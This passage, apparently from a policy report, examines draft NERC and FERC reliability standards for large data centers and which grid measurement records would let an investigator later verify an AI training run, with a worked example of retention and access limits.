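The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, then set a deadline for binding rules because it wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. FERC's July 16 order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), directs NERC to file initial standards by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. The order does not specify what data centers must record or how long anyone must keep the records.

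NERC published drafts in August for a 30-day comment period. NERC's *Standards Announcement* (2026) lists three new standards, two of which would create or preserve measurements:

| Draft standard | What it would require | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-002-1, operational data | Data centers supply whatever readings grid operators specify for planning and live monitoring | The grid operators that receive them |
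| CLO-003-1, disturbance monitoring | Breaker records, fault waveforms and continuous disturbance data, with synchronized clocks | The owner of each recorder, who must supply data on request |

CLO-002-1 contains no universal list of readings. One grid operator could request power readings every two seconds and another every ten, so their records could differ as much as they do today. Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026) summarizes the August drafts but gives no retention period for either standard.

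Under CLO-003-1, whoever owns a site's main transformer would be responsible for the fault and disturbance recorders on its high-voltage side. The transformer belongs to the utility at some sites and to the data center's owner at others. Where it belongs to the data center's owner, the standard could produce much better measurements of a training site but leave the only full copy with the company under investigation. Data-center owners would also record when their own breakers opened and closed, including those for on-site generators. These records could show when a generator was connected, which the utility's billing meter does not, but they would not show how much power it produced.

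An earlier draft of the standard set a retention period of 20 calendar days, the same as for wind and solar plants, according to Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026). It also required clocks accurate to within one millisecond. Uptime, which advises data-center operators and commented on the draft, recommends keeping data from grid disturbances for at least three years. That would preserve records of more faults, but not necessarily of any normal training.

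A companion standard, CLO-001-1, would require data-center owners to tell grid planners how they expect to use their computers and to update that information at least once every 13 months. These records could help an investigator find sites that had declared AI training, but they would rely on owners to report accurately.

The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

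NERC's reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads passed a final industry ballot in October and went to NERC's board (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (POWER Magazine, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM's proposal is meant to keep data centers connected during disturbances like the one in July (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026).

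None of these requirements was binding in early December 2026. In August, Brinckman (2026) estimated in *NERC Computational Load Standards* that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027. Under a July draft timetable in *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026), half of existing sites would then have to install their recorders within three years, and all of them by January 1, 2032.

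### A request nine months later

Suppose a 100 MW site trains a model from January 1 to March 31, with power swinging by 12 MW at 0.4 Hz. On December 31, an investigator asks for the records. The next table compares a utility that keeps its fast data only as long as PRC-002-4 requires with one that has an archive like Dominion's. This assumes the standard applies to the site's recorder, which may not be the case.

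| Record | Utility with short retention | Utility with a long archive | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing intervals | Probably all 8,640 readings of 15 minutes | The same | Utility |
| SCADA history | Perhaps minute or hourly averages | Readings every few seconds | Utility, perhaps the RTO |
| State-estimator cases | A few saved snapshots, if any | More snapshots, each with one load figure | Utility or RTO |
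| Phasor data | None | 30 reports a second, or shorter-interval averages | Transmission owner |
| Waveforms | None, unless engineers saved a fault | Saved faults, each covering seconds or minutes | Owner of the recorder |
| Demand response records | Results of any events during the run | The same, perhaps with live telemetry | RTO and customer's representative |
| Compliance evidence | Proof that the recorder was working | The same | Transmission owner |

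The first utility may delete phasor data on a rolling basis. It must keep measurements from January 1 only until January 10, and those from the final day of the run only until April 9. By the time the investigator asks, all the phasor data could have been gone for more than eight months. The billing meter would also have overwritten its own data for the period, leaving the utility's copy as the main record.

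That copy would still show that the site used about 216 GWh and when its load rose and fell, to within about 15 minutes. The investigator could calculate an upper limit on the computation but could not see any of the run's roughly 3.1 million power swings. If one-minute SCADA averages survived, they might show pauses for checkpoints. A 20-second pause with the load at 60 MW would lower a one-minute average by about 13 MW, but a 15-minute billing average by only 0.9 MW.

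The investigator could use the second utility's phasor data to measure the 0.4 Hz oscillation, find when it changed and compare it with data from other sites. To prove that the load was one training run, the investigator would still need the developer's job logs. The utility does not hold those logs, and the power-system standards do not require anyone to keep them.

Getting access to the data could be as hard as finding it. PRC-002-4 lets NERC, its regional bodies and the organizations that oversee grid reliability request measurements, but it doesn't give AI inspectors that right. NERC's rules also protect confidential information, including in its published reports. An investigator would generally need legal authority or the customer's consent to obtain site records.

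An early request to preserve the data would matter more than a detailed one later. If the investigator had asked the first utility on February 1 to save everything it still had, the data would have gone back to January 23 with 10-day retention, or January 13 with 20-day retention. The utility could then have kept recording until the run ended.
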